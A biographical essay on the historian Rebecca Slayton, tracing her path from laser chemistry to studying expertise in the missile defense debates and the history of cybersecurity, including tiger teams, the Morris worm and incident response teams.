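# Rebecca Slayton: from physical chemistry to the history of security technology

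## Training in chemistry and the move to history, 1992 to 2005

Rebecca Slayton is a historian of science and technology at Cornell University. She studies how technical experts win trust when nobody can fully test their claims about security. Her best-known works are *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of the American debate over missile defense, and a group of studies on cybersecurity. Her profile at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) describes her subject as the relationships among risk, governance and expertise since the Second World War. Before turning to that subject, she worked in a laser laboratory and earned a doctorate in physical chemistry.

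Slayton now works in science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how people make, come to trust, and use scientific knowledge and technology. An STS scholar writing about a weapon might ask who counts as an expert on it, or why a congressional committee believes one calculation about it but not another. The US National Science Foundation funds some of this work, including through a program it describes as supporting research on the social and strategic choices that influence new knowledge and innovation.

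The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the subject that drew Slayton into STS, was a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in a speech in March 1983, saying he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Lasers and other directed-energy weapons, which would strike a missile with a beam instead of a projectile, were only part of the program, and Reagan's speech did not mention them. But they caught the public's imagination, and the program was soon nicknamed Star Wars. A large protest movement was then demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Slayton has argued that Reagan's promise of a technical escape weakened that movement without addressing its concerns.

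### From surface chemistry to laser ultrasound

The dates of Slayton's education and early posts come from her Cornell CV (Slayton, 2015). She entered Westmont College in Santa Barbara, California, in 1992, with a prize for the most promising incoming chemistry student. She graduated as valedictorian in May 1996 with a bachelor's degree in chemistry. By then she had done research on how molecules behave on a solid surface, which led to two papers with her as first author. The first, published in the *Journal of Physical Chemistry* in 1995, dealt with how the hydrocarbons butane, hexane and octane stick to one face of an aluminum oxide crystal and how quickly they leave it. The second, in 1996, dealt with the chemical effects of light on trans-stilbene on the same crystal face. She also spent a year advising other students on their writing.

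She went on to Harvard University, where she was teaching general chemistry by the autumn of 1996. She first planned to study proteins using time-resolved infrared spectroscopy, which tracks fast changes in molecules through the infrared light they absorb. The National Science Foundation gave her a three-year graduate fellowship for this proposal, and she and the chemist Philip Anfinrud published a review of the method in 1997.

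In September 1997 Slayton became a visiting scientist in the chemistry department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she stayed until Harvard awarded her the doctorate in May 2002. At MIT she published with Keith Nelson, a chemist who used very short laser pulses to make and measure sound waves. Her thesis, "Developing a transient grating technique to probe fast acoustic dynamics in liquids", did not involve proteins.

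### How a transient grating works

A transient grating is a pattern of stripes that two laser pulses create inside a material for a very short time. The experimenter splits one pulse into two beams and crosses them in the sample. Where the beams overlap they interfere, so that bright stripes alternate with dark ones. The spacing d between neighboring bright stripes depends on the wavelength λ of the light and the angle θ between the beams:

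d = λ / (2 sin(θ/2))

The material in the bright stripes absorbs light, heats up almost instantly and expands, while the material in the dark stripes stays cool. This leaves a regular ripple in the sample's density. The sudden expansion also launches two sound waves that travel in opposite directions across the stripes, each with a wavelength equal to d. The experimenter therefore chooses the wavelength of the sound by setting the angle between the beams.

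Another laser beam, the probe, detects the result. A regularly spaced structure deflects light at a definite angle, as the fine tracks on a compact disc do, so the ripple sends part of the probe beam off in a new direction, where a detector collects it. *Mask Pattern Transferred Transient Grating Technique for Molecular-Dynamics Study in Solutions* (2007), a chapter of a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, explains why chemists value this signal: its changes over time reveal processes in a solution such as the transfer of electrons. In the acoustic version, the ripple grows and shrinks as the two sound waves pass through each other, and the deflected light varies in step. Its frequency f, multiplied by the stripe spacing, gives the speed of sound c:

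c = f × d

For example, stripes 10 micrometers apart in a liquid that carries sound at 2,000 meters per second would produce a 200-megahertz signal. The faster the oscillation dies away, the more strongly the material damps the sound.

The same measurement can reveal the thickness of a thin metal film. When the sound's wavelength is long compared with the film's thickness, the wave extends into the layers underneath, and its speed depends on how much of each material it passes through. In 2001, Slayton, Alexei Maznev and Nelson published a paper on measuring film thickness in multi-layer metal stacks. The review *Optical Generation and Characterization of Acoustic Waves in Thin Films* (2000) stresses the advantage of leaving the sample intact, as such measurements do, and the importance of thin films to both industry and basic science.

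Slayton's doctoral work appeared in two linked papers in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* in February 2004. The first covered the generation and detection of sound in thin metal films by transient grating. In the second, *Picosecond acoustic transmission measurements. II*, Slayton and Nelson (2004) studied structural relaxation in glycerol, the process by which the molecules of a liquid rearrange themselves after a disturbance. Glycerol is a syrupy liquid that is easy to supercool, meaning to cool below its freezing point without crystallizing.

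Sound waves can be used to measure how quickly the molecules in a supercooled liquid rearrange. As the liquid cools, its molecules take longer to rearrange, until it has in effect become a glass. If one cycle of a sound wave lasts much longer than the rearrangement, the molecules keep up and the liquid yields. If the cycle is much shorter, the molecules have no time to move, so the liquid behaves like a stiff solid and carries sound faster. When the two times are about equal, the liquid absorbs much of the wave's energy. A later transient grating experiment, *Impulsive stimulated scatttering signal in supercooled liquids with Debye or Havriliak-Negami relaxation* (2021), shows the stiffening directly. The speed of sound in glycerol rose as the liquid cooled, at all three stripe spacings.

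Each sound frequency reveals only molecular motion at a matching pace, so chemists want measurements across as wide a range of frequencies as possible. Crossed beams alone cannot supply the highest ones, because the stripes of light can be no closer together than half a wavelength. In a liquid like glycerol, this limits the sound to several gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). One way to reach higher frequencies is to fire a very short laser pulse at a thin metal film, which turns the light into a sharp burst of sound, and to send that burst through a layer of liquid. Klieber (2010) used this method in *Ultrafast Photo-Acoustic Spectroscopy of Super-Cooled Liquids*, a later doctoral thesis under Nelson. The order of Slayton's two papers, metal films first and glycerol second, fits the same logic. Because liquids damp gigahertz sound extremely strongly at some temperatures, Klieber had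 to build a cell that squeezed the liquid into layers from less than a nanometer to a few micrometers thick. He used it to measure glycerol from about 10 to 200 gigahertz, then combined his results with those from other techniques to test a theory of how liquids turn to glass. Slayton's doctoral work was an early part of this long program in one laboratory, and she had left well before Klieber's measurements.

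### Reasons for leaving the laboratory

Slayton explained the change of field some twenty years later, in a conversation with John Markoff, a former technology reporter for the *New York Times*. The conversation is an episode of *Human Centered*, a podcast from a Stanford research center, titled *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise*. Her account of her motives is therefore a recollection, and the interview is a little loose on chronology. She places Reagan's speech just after the original *Star Wars* trilogy, although the third film opened two months after the speech.

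In the years of the Austin Powers films, friends who visited Slayton's laboratory all wanted to see her laser. They meant a weapon like the giant laser that the films' villain, Dr. Evil, uses to threaten the world. Slayton found this funny because in her experience lasers made terrible weapons. They were inefficient and "flaky", and she spent most of her time as a chemist trying to get the equipment to work. She began to wonder why the public saw lasers so differently, and this became one of her motives for studying the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the obvious place to look.

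She also felt confined by her training. She told Markoff that her doctoral adviser "had a hammer in search of a nail" and found many good nails, but she did not want a single technique to limit the questions she could ask. History and the social sciences seemed freer, though she admitted that this was partly an illusion, since any new discipline takes a lot of intellectual effort. At first she still wanted to quantify things, as a chemist would, but she was also quite suspicious of the numbers, and she only gradually moved towards historical narrative.

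Of her motives, an interest in the public authority of scientists did the most to shape her later work. She wanted to know how scientists persuade policymakers, and why an argument that convinces one audience can fail with another. This motive also has the best evidence from the time. Her research proposal to the National Science Foundation, written before she finished her doctorate, focuses on the political role of scientists. Her memory is the only source for the stories about the visitors and the hammer, though nothing in the CV conflicts with them.

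The CV also shows that she started writing for the public before she left chemistry. In the summer of 2000 she worked as a science reporter at the *Sacramento Bee*, a daily newspaper in California, on an American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowship that places young scientists in newsrooms. She published eleven stories in ten weeks, some on the front page. The next year she wrote freelance summaries of new physics papers for *Physical Review Focus*, a publication for general readers. Slayton did not mention either job to Markoff as a reason for moving to history, but her experience as a reporter left her well placed to ask how newspapers had presented SDI.

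Markoff asked Slayton whether she had faced the ethical dilemmas of military funding. "I have never accepted DOD [Department of Defense] funding," she replied, adding that the National Science Foundation had paid for all her work as a physical scientist. Her graduate fellowship from the foundation covers 1997 to 2000, and she names no funder for the last two years of the doctorate. Others in the laboratory took Defense Department money for research on explosives. She described her own research as abstract and without any near-term application. That description fits the glycerol experiments better than the paper on film thickness, though neither line of work had an evident military use.

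It was natural to ask a laser scientist this question, because SDI had funded university research that looked just as remote from weapons. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* described a Cornell electrical engineer who saw the program simply as a way to fund research on growing semiconductor crystals. Critics objected to the idea of the defense and to universities' role in it. By the time of Slayton's doctorate, the dispute had cooled and the government had folded SDI into its wider missile defense effort.

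### Retraining at MIT and Stanford

Slayton retrained through a two-year National Science Foundation postdoctoral fellowship rather than a second doctorate. She held the fellowship in MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society from June 2002 to August 2004. Grantome's copy of the award record, *Public Science*, lists an $84,000 grant starting in February 2002, three months before she received her degree. She had evidently decided to change fields while still working in Nelson's laboratory.

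Both of her sponsors already worked in the field she wanted to enter. Hugh Gusterson, the principal investigator, studied the people who design nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation's *Gusterson, Hugh* lists a 1994 grant to him for a project on weapons scientists after the Cold War. David Kaiser had also come to history from science. According to WGBH's *David Kaiser*, he earned Harvard doctorates in physics in 1997 and in the history of science in 2000, and he wrote about American physics during the Cold War while continuing his research in cosmology.

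The project, "Public Science: Discourse on the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983-1988", started from the paradox that scientific knowledge is part of everyday life, yet people often imagine scientists as above everyday concerns. SDI was a good test case because the same scientists had been both government advisers and political activists. Their two roles heightened an old tension in American politics between the need for technical experts and the fear of being ruled by them.

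Slayton proposed to follow the debate through three groups: scientists in politics, the journalists who reported on them, and the public. She would interview scientists and compare their technical assessments with their political statements. She would also examine how newspapers, magazines and television each shaped the science they presented, and read letters to editors for the public's side of the debate. During the project, she would take courses in the history and sociology of science and in media studies, and teach an undergraduate seminar.

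The plan did not include computing. Slayton told Markoff that she had expected to write about the physicists, and noticed only after she was into the material that computer scientists were arguing about SDI in a quite different way. That contrast became the subject of her first book. In October 2003, little more than a year into the fellowship, she was already presenting a conference paper on computer professionals in the Star Wars debate.

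She still did some laboratory work. From 2002 to 2004 she directed the Lambda project at MIT, which brought in high school students from underserved communities to work with modern laser equipment. She renovated the room, built an experiment and worked with the students every week. In 2005 she and Nelson published an article about the project in *Physics Education*.

In September 2004 Slayton moved to Stanford for an eleven-month science fellowship at CISAC. The center had set up these fellowships in the 1980s for people in roughly her position. Spangenburg reported in *How to Study Arms Control* that scientists had long been prominent in the arms control debate but had few chances in mid-career to learn its technical and political sides. The physicist Sidney Drell, then co-director of the center, wanted to "restock the talent pool" of scientists able to criticize policy or advise on it.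 By Slayton's time the center's interests had widened. In the year after her fellowship, its seven science fellows included a physicist working on the nuclear test ban treaty, a mathematician analyzing counterterrorism operations, and Sonja Schmid, who was writing a book about Soviet nuclear power. Schmid and Slayton later founded an STS seminar at Stanford.

Slayton's proposal for the CISAC year was "Encoding Security Risks: Command and Control for Missile Defense". Command and control means the computers, communication links and procedures through which commanders direct weapons. Slayton had set out two years earlier to study scientists and their public image, but she now proposed to study the part of a missile defense that depended most on software, alongside people who worked on security policy. When the fellowship ended in August 2005, she stayed at Stanford as a lecturer in its Program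 in Science, Technology, and Society.

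## Physicists, computer scientists and missile defense, 2004 to 2015

Slayton stayed in Stanford's STS program until August 2011, lecturing and directing its honors program. She taught a course called "Controversy and Closure: The Politics of Technical Expertise", a title that also roughly describes her research in those years. Her interest in how scientists persuade policymakers now centered on why some technical objections to missile defense influenced decisions in Washington while others, apparently just as sound, did not.

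Her first article on the subject, *Speaking as Scientists* (2004), compared the physicists and computer professionals who responded to Reagan's call for a missile defense. Both groups quarreled publicly over the Strategic Defense Initiative. The physicists reached some agreement because they could all appeal to the laws of nature, but the computer professionals never did and stayed divided between theory and practice.

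### Laws of nature and fallible software

Physicists who criticized SDI could afford to be generous to it. As Slayton explained in Human Centered, they would assume that all the technology worked perfectly, then calculate the best it could do. Much of this was geometry. Take a laser on the ground in the United States, aimed at a missile rising from a silo 8,000 kilometers away. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it reaches a height h:

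h = R (1/cos(s/R) − 1)

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers, s is the distance along the ground, and s/R is an angle in radians. The result is a height of about 14,000 kilometers, whereas a missile's engines burn out at a few hundred. No improvement to the laser changes this, so the designer has to put the weapon, or at least a mirror, into space, where other physical limits apply.

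The computer scientists, who had no such limit to cite, argued from experience that complex software never works properly the first time anyone uses it for real. Programmers catch many errors in the laboratory, but some appear only in actual operation, and they remove those by running the system, watching it fail and correcting it. A missile defense would have to work during its first nuclear attack, and nobody can stage a trial nuclear war. In a talk that Kanakia reported in *Who Speaks for Science?*, Slayton asked how anyone could expect a system more complex than any in use to work correctly the first time.

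This argument appealed to common sense. Slayton remarked that people who know no physics still understand Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. But a physical limit applies however good the engineers are, whereas the computer scientists were claiming only that, without realistic use, nobody would have good reason to trust the system. Supporters of SDI could reply, in Slayton's paraphrase, "roll up your sleeves, be a better engineer". They could admit that every earlier program had contained errors and still insist that a better team would succeed this time, and no experiment short of war could refute that.

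The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Some prominent physicists, including Edward Teller, backed SDI, and a limit that rules out one design may not rule out another, as the laser example shows. The physicists' advantage was that they shared rules for working out which designs a limit ruled out.

Slayton's next article, *Discursive Choices* (2007), examined a different kind of opposition, a nationwide boycott in which scientists refused SDI research money. The boycotters had to decide whether to speak as technical experts or as political activists. Physicists could draw on professional authority when they said the system would fail, but they entered a political dispute when they said it would wreck arms control. Slayton argued that ways of speaking were both a resource and a constraint, whereas earlier research on how experts address the public had tended to treat them as one or the other.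 The boycotters' choices helped them challenge military research at universities, but also kept their identity as scientists in line with existing institutions.

### Disciplinary repertoires

Slayton's book *Arguments that Count* (MIT Press, 2013) grew out of the question of command and control that she had taken to CISAC in 2004. A biography on the IT History Society website, written while she was a Stanford lecturer, describes it as a work in progress on how scientific advisers had treated the computing side of missile defense.

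Slayton's CV lists several short appointments before then. She was a visiting assistant professor in the University of Minnesota's history of science and technology program from September 2011 to May 2012, then spent the summer at the University of Edinburgh on a senior research fellowship from the engineering firm Arup and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In September 2012 she returned to Stanford for two years as a lecturer in public policy. She was also a visiting scholar at CISAC in the first year. In the second, she was a fellow there and coordinated science and technology policy for the public policy program.

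The central idea of *Arguments that Count* developed from Slayton's 2009 essay *Disciplining Technopolitics*, which used the term "disciplined projections" for predictions that follow the accepted mathematical rules of a science. Physicists made such projections about idealized systems, and so could speak with what she called disciplinary objectivity. In the book, she broadened the idea to a "disciplinary repertoire", the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to frame a new problem.

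A repertoire makes it possible to calculate some risks and not others. Advisers in the 1950s knew that a defense against intercontinental missiles would need high-speed computers. They analyzed the radars and interceptors, which they could assess using physics, but they had no accepted way to estimate the chance that a large program would fail. According to Slayton, advisers could assess the risks of complex software with authority only decades later, after computing had become an established science.

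A repertoire also helps experts persuade. The physicist Philip Webber reviewed the book for *Physics World* in *The problem of missile defence* (2014). He explained that experts use their repertoire to separate the supposedly objective, technical part of a problem from the openly political part. A calculation of a radar's range sounds purely technical, even when the real dispute is over whether to build the radar. For Slayton, technical experts are therefore always skilled at presenting and persuading too.

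### From air defense to Star Wars

The book's first case is air defense. In the 1950s the US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers for directing the defense against Soviet bombers. Slayton told Markoff that the early air defense systems produced the first real-time computing, in which a machine keeps pace with events, and the first major computer networks. But the designers had given little thought to the information processing. Joseph Page, a US Air Force major who reviewed the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, highlighted her account of the programming problems that followed. IBM was short of staff and planned the programming badly. The Air Force also favored "concurrency", starting the next stage of a project before finishing the last. Each system was more complex than the one before, and the programmers had to move on before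 they could finish testing it.

So people who had worked on such systems knew early on that software was hard, but theirs was craft knowledge, which a presidential adviser could not use in calculations. When the president's science advisers, led by Jerome Wiesner, examined the Army's Nike-Zeus interceptor, they wrote that it "appears to have been well designed from a data processing point of view". Page called this a wholehearted approval of Nike-Zeus, but the sentence he quoted covers only the data processing. He also reported Slayton's finding that computing then went unmentioned for more than a decade. She presumably meant in official advice, since computer professionals were raising the matter publicly by the late 1960s.

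Prestige was part of the reason. After the Second World War, physicists were credited with the atomic bomb, or blamed for it, and they formed the core of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Computing had no comparable standing. Physicists also had strong arguments against missile defense. One of them, Herbert York, told Congress in 1963 that offensive missiles would always have the advantage over defensive ones. Building more missiles is often the cheapest way to counter a better defense.

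The dispute over Safeguard, the Nixon administration's plan to defend American missile bases with nuclear-armed interceptors, brought the computing argument to the public. Computer professionals were among the many scientists who called such defenses infeasible. Their opponents easily dismissed them as pessimists. Programmers were already complaining of a "software crisis", in which large projects ran late, cost too much and did not work. Slayton called her chapter on the Safeguard debate "What Crisis?".

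By the time of SDI, according to Kanakia's report of Slayton's talk, computer scientists had gained social and intellectual status, and the Defense Department was putting more of them on its expert panels. Their public statements also had more authority because they used mathematical models to analyze complex systems they had not worked on themselves. Earlier programmers had less authority, even though they had direct experience of air defense.

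They were also better organized. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of the nuclear freeze movement in about 1982 and had its roots among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Defense Department panel, saying that nobody could write reliable software for a Star Wars system. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. His resignation changed the public debate, but the Pentagon already knew about the problem. Stephen Cimbala, a political scientist at Penn State, noted in his review for the online forum H-Diplo (Cimbala 2014) that Slayton had found software to be the dominant computing challenge in the department's very first SDI studies.

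Slayton's accounts of this period differ in emphasis. In 2004 she stressed that the computer professionals remained fragmented, and in 2009 that they relied on common sense. In the book she described them as having their own repertoire and using it with more success. These accounts can all be true, since by 1985 the computer scientists had enough authority to make front-page news, but not enough to settle the question the way a calculation about horizons could.

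One remark in the book suggests a simpler explanation for the long neglect of software. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a leading critic of SDI, expected the systems to fail for physical reasons, and asked "why should I waste my time on software?" At IBM he almost certainly had access to people who understood programming, but he ignored software because he thought he already had a sufficient argument. This fits Slayton's view that experts use the tools they have, but it also suggests that some physicists passed over the computing argument because they did not need it, rather than because they could not assess it.

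### Reviews and a prize

The reviewers accepted the main argument. Cimbala called the book "very informative and original" and raised no serious objection. He was most interested in its distinction between missile defense as a physical system, which has better prospects than it did during the Cold War because there are fewer missiles to stop, and as an information system, which has become harder because the threats are more varied and keep changing.

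Webber expected some readers to find the idea of a disciplinary repertoire controversial, but thought it useful for "stripping away the pretence" that science can be objective about highly political matters. He objected that Slayton used only American sources, although British groups such as Electronics and Computing for Peace had made the same software arguments in the 1980s. Webber was not a neutral reader, since he chaired Scientists for Global Responsibility, which had absorbed some of those groups. He also objected that she left out funding and lobbying, which is still the most important criticism the book received. Slayton can explain why politicians heard one objection and not another, but this does not show how much any objection affected what the government built if contractors and their allies in Congress wanted the program anyway.

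Page, who had the opposite background as an officer at a military space operations center, also praised the book. He saw no obvious agenda in it for or against missile defense. But he complained that it covers little physics despite its subtitle, and he thought a full analysis of both the physics and the computing would have been more useful to the officials who spend billions of dollars on these systems. The chapter titles of *Arguments that Count* support his description, since four mention software and none mentions physics. But Slayton was studying how other people had assessed missile defense, not whether it works, and for that purpose computing, the neglected subject, deserved more of the space.

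In 2015 the book won the Computer History Museum Prize. SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, published the citation as *2015 Computer History Museum Prize*. The citation commends the book's "careful, original research and clear writing" and its treatment of the institutions and rhetoric behind each side's arguments. It also recommends the book to readers interested in other fields where people promote heavy spending on technology as the answer to an existential problem. Slayton had served on the prize committee from 2012 to 2014 and chaired it in 2013.

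### "Proven" and "adaptable" defenses

In the summer of 2014, shortly before she left Stanford for Cornell, Slayton applied her argument to weapons already in service. In *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, she argued that no system could be both "proven" and "adaptable," as the Pentagon's 2010 review of missile defense had called for. Proven meant extensively tested, and adaptable meant that commanders could move a system quickly to a new region and connect it to the defenses already there.

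She based this on a distinction the software engineer Fred Brooks drew in 1987. Physicists presume that universal laws govern the complexity they deal with, while programmers deal with "arbitrary complexity" because their software has to fit whatever equipment and institutions people happen to have. Missile defense software has to connect radars, satellites and interceptors with the procedures of American, European, Japanese and South Korean commands. Export controls and mistrust between allies add more requirements. When any of these changes, the software has to change too, which can introduce new errors.

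Even a slight change in conditions can make software fail. In 2007, six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan for the first time when their computers crashed as the planes crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation, fuel information and much of their communications, and followed their refueling tankers home. Engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours, but a missile defense system would have far less time, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour.

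Slayton wrote that when officials called a missile defense proven, they usually meant that it had worked on a test range. By then, the Navy's SM-3 interceptor had hit its target in 19 of 23 tests, the Army's THAAD system in 11 of 11, and the ground-based system that protects the United States in 8 of 16. But testers choose the targets and tell the crews roughly when to expect them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot, a shorter-range defense, had intercepted all six of the test targets she mentioned. During the war, Iraqi Scud missiles broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and corkscrewed unpredictably, and the Patriot missed in at least 28 of 29 attempts.

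The worst failure of that war came from a timing error in the Patriot's computer. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic can store only approximately, so the error grew the longer it ran. The designers had expected crews to restart it at least once a day, but batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia ran for days at a time. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, during which a Scud travels more than half a kilometer. On February 25, 1991, the error caused a battery to miss a Scud that killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran, one day before the corrected software arrived.

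Combat also brings friendly aircraft into range. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force blamed several software-related problems, including poor performance by the system meant to tell friend from foe. It also found that operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

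The evidence for these cases varies in strength. The figure of 28 misses comes from George Lewis and Theodore Postol's analysis of video footage, whose conclusions the Army disputed. Postol, a physicist at MIT, was a lifelong opponent of missile defense. The Noahpinion post *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense* later argued that he and other experts had served the critics badly, though it acknowledged that he had plenty of scientific arguments. The Dhahran and friendly-fire cases rest instead on government investigations, and they are also the clearest examples of software failing when conditions changed.

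Slayton accepted that well-tested missile defenses might provide some insurance, and she did not conclude that the United States should give them up. She reported the Army's claim that in 2003 an improved Patriot stopped nine out of nine missiles heading for places it was defending, and wrote that this version might count as truly proven against those particular targets. Her standard was very high because she had nuclear weapons in mind. In the Second World War, shooting down a tenth of the bombers was enough to deter an attacker, but one nuclear warhead can destroy a city. She called the Pentagon's policy "a contradiction in terms", but the Pentagon had asked only for extensive testing, so she was holding the policy to a stricter definition of "proven" than its own. A defense that stops most conventional missiles can still be worth having.

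## Cornell, cybersecurity experts and the Reppy Institute, from 2014

Slayton joined Cornell's faculty in 2014, with a joint appointment in the STS department and the Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies. The institute began as a peace studies program that Cornell started during the Vietnam War. In April 2010, at the program's fortieth anniversary, Cornell renamed it for Judith Reppy, who was retiring. According to Mount Holyoke's *Judith Voris Reppy '58* (2012), Reppy was an economist who had struggled to find a job teaching economics. The new program hired her as a research associate because it needed an economist and few were interested in peace studies. She stayed at Cornell for more than thirty years. The institute now offers courses and research on subjects such as arms control, terrorism and reconciliation after wars.

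Slayton has served as the institute's director, according to a biography from Protect Our Power, an electrical grid security group that lists her as an adviser. She was an associate professor by January 2020. She still held that rank and the joint post in January 2023, when she gave a talk at Stanford announced in CISAC's *Shadowing Cybersecurity* (2023).

### Experts who cannot prove their claims

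At Cornell, Slayton's main subject became the people who protect computers. The National Science Foundation supported this work from July 1, 2016 to June 30, 2021 with a CAREER grant, its award for promising early-career faculty. The project, "Enacting Cybersecurity Expertise", used the electric power industry as its main example. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, a public summary of the project, describes a plan to study experts at three scales: small groups, institutions such as companies and standards bodies, and relations between states. Slayton would interview practitioners and observe them at work.

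She also received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers for the project. The National Science Foundation lists the award under 2017, while her CISAC biography gives 2019. These are probably the years of the nomination and the announcement, respectively.

In *Enacting Cybersecurity Expertise*, a poster for a research meeting, Slayton (2015) posed the question behind the project, which was how security experts become credible. Expertise requires trust as well as skill, but no system is perfectly secure, and nobody can even prove that an intruder has not already broken in.

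Slayton argues that cybersecurity experts demonstrate their skill by exposing weaknesses. If a tester breaks into a company's network, the company learns that the network has a flaw and that the tester is good enough to find it, but if the tester fails, it learns only that this person did not get in using these methods. Slayton told Markoff on Human Centered that this would look odd in another profession, since a doctor does not prove her competence by breaking a patient's arm.

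Other engineers can offer better evidence, such as estimates of how often a missile hits its target or a computer chip fails. Cybersecurity experts face attackers who study the defenses and change methods, so a good record may mean little against the next attempt. Slayton calls the experts' response "shadowing" cybersecurity, because they make some risks visible and apparently controllable while admitting that others remain in the shadows.

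The practice is about as old as the field. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of the US military's computer experts, Slayton described the "tiger teams" that American intelligence organizations used in the late 1960s and early 1970s. These teams tried to break into the best computer systems of the day and always succeeded. Computer scientists then wanted better evidence of security than a failed break-in. With money from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Air Force, they tried to prove mathematically that a system enforced its designers' security rules. They never produced a provably secure computer, though the effort created a community of security specialists. Even a successful proof would have covered only those rules, and not, for example, an employee who gives away a password.

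People can still compare systems and reject the worst, even if they cannot prove the best one secure. In the 1980s the NSA began grading commercial products against published criteria, and a federal committee ordered that by 1992 agencies use only operating systems graded "C2" or higher for national security information. Slayton found evidence that this order improved the security of products on the market. But C2 was a fairly low grade, and the staff who bought the approved systems did not know how to build secure networks out of them.

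### The Morris worm and the response teams

On November 2, 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spread to thousands of computers on the internet. It kept them too busy to do normal work, and the network came to a halt. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student whose father worked at the NSA, wrote the worm. He seems to have intended a harmless experiment, but a programming mistake let the worm run out of control.

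The internet was then mainly a research network whose users trusted one another. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) explains that the worm exploited this trust as well as software flaws, since some computers accepted users from other "trusted" machines without a password. The repair also depended on trust, as computer scientists around the United States spent two days phoning and emailing each other fixes. They sometimes wondered whether a fix was really a virus or whether the person on the phone was really from MIT, and they relied on knowing each other personally to overcome these doubts.

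Slayton told Markoff that, at least after the worm, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, which sponsored the internet, knowingly accepted that it would remain vulnerable. She called it a misconception that the network was insecure in that period because its designers had not foreseen the problem. DARPA understood that a really secure system would need strict rules and limited access, but its managers wanted a network that people could keep changing. They paid for research on security and set up teams to respond when something went wrong.

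Slayton and Clarke put less weight on choice. They argue that the early technical standards assumed a small community of trusted researchers, and that by 1988 those standards were built into so many machines and habits that they were hard to change. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on how much blame the managers deserve. If tightening the network's security was no longer practical, DARPA's decision to favor openness was partly an acceptance of the existing network.

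Slayton also noted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made hacking a crime, but the companies that sold insecure computers and software have never faced a penalty for failing to provide better security. Morris was the first person convicted under the act, though he did not go to prison.

DARPA's first response team was the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Defense Department announced it on December 6, 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work there part-time. Some of the early staff knew nothing about computer security. They answered the telephone, wrote down the problem and passed it to someone with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping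 other countries start response teams.

These teams do not fit neatly with the idea that security experts win trust by breaking things. According to a guide from the late 1990s, a new recruit's willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with the public mattered far more than technical experience. The center became credible by being reliable, answering at any hour and keeping confidences. The worm had already exposed the weakness, and the responders needed callers to trust them to handle it properly. Slayton's broader view of expertise, as skill together with the trust of those who rely on it, explains their success better than her paradox does.

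Trust became harder to maintain as the field grew. In 1989 another worm infected computers around the world, and teams at different sites analyzed it separately. Small errors in their analyses hid that they were all looking at the same worm. The following year, a group of teams set up a system for cooperating, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, including 42 American teams and 23 commercial ones. Some members worried that companies would be reluctant to share information with competitors.

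The responders hoped that worldwide standards could replace personal acquaintance. Slayton and Clarke, who drew on oral histories with seventeen early leaders, found that this only partly worked. Encryption spread everywhere, and by 1998 FIRST required every applicant to supply a key for secure messages. A common format for reporting attacks was much less successful. It had so many options that Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic team, joked that he "could define my mother-in-law" with it, and two teams had to agree in detail on how to use it before it was any help.

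Personal contact mattered in training too. The European teams designed a Thursday-and-Friday course for newcomers and soon added a social event on the Friday night because participants wanted time to get to know each other. Asian teams built their own regional organization, which helped members work across languages. In 2004, while nationalist hackers in China and Korea were attacking Japanese sites over historical grievances, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise without waiting for an official agreement.

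Slayton and Clarke argued that computer maintenance is not inherently local, although historians often treat maintenance that way, since the teams sent warnings and fixes all over the world. Much of the teams' system remained regional because people came to trust colleagues they could meet, and because regional bodies such as the European Commission paid for the work. This also qualifies the historian Theodore Porter's argument that standards and certificates replaced personal trust as societies became more anonymous. Here the standards were useful mainly to people who already trusted one another or the institutions behind them.

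### Certified ethical hackers

*The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker* (Slayton, 2017) examines certification as another way to trust strangers. In July 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Edward Snowden, who had just leaked many secret NSA documents, was a "certified ethical hacker". The credential's founders quickly distanced themselves from what he had done and pointed to its code of ethics, while some Indian newspapers reported with pride that he had trained in Delhi. Slayton used these reactions to show that the credential was selling the skill and mystique of hackers without their reputation for crime.

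Security certificates began with people who audited computer systems. William Murray, a leader among them, recalled suggesting the idea in the mid-1980s to separate professionals from "amateurs", meaning hackers. Several professional societies founded a certifying body in 1989. It launched its main exam in 1994 and required successful candidates to swear to follow its code of ethics. Employers liked the exam partly because it reassured them that highly technical people would behave well in a business. By October 2003, a trade magazine had counted 76 security certificates.

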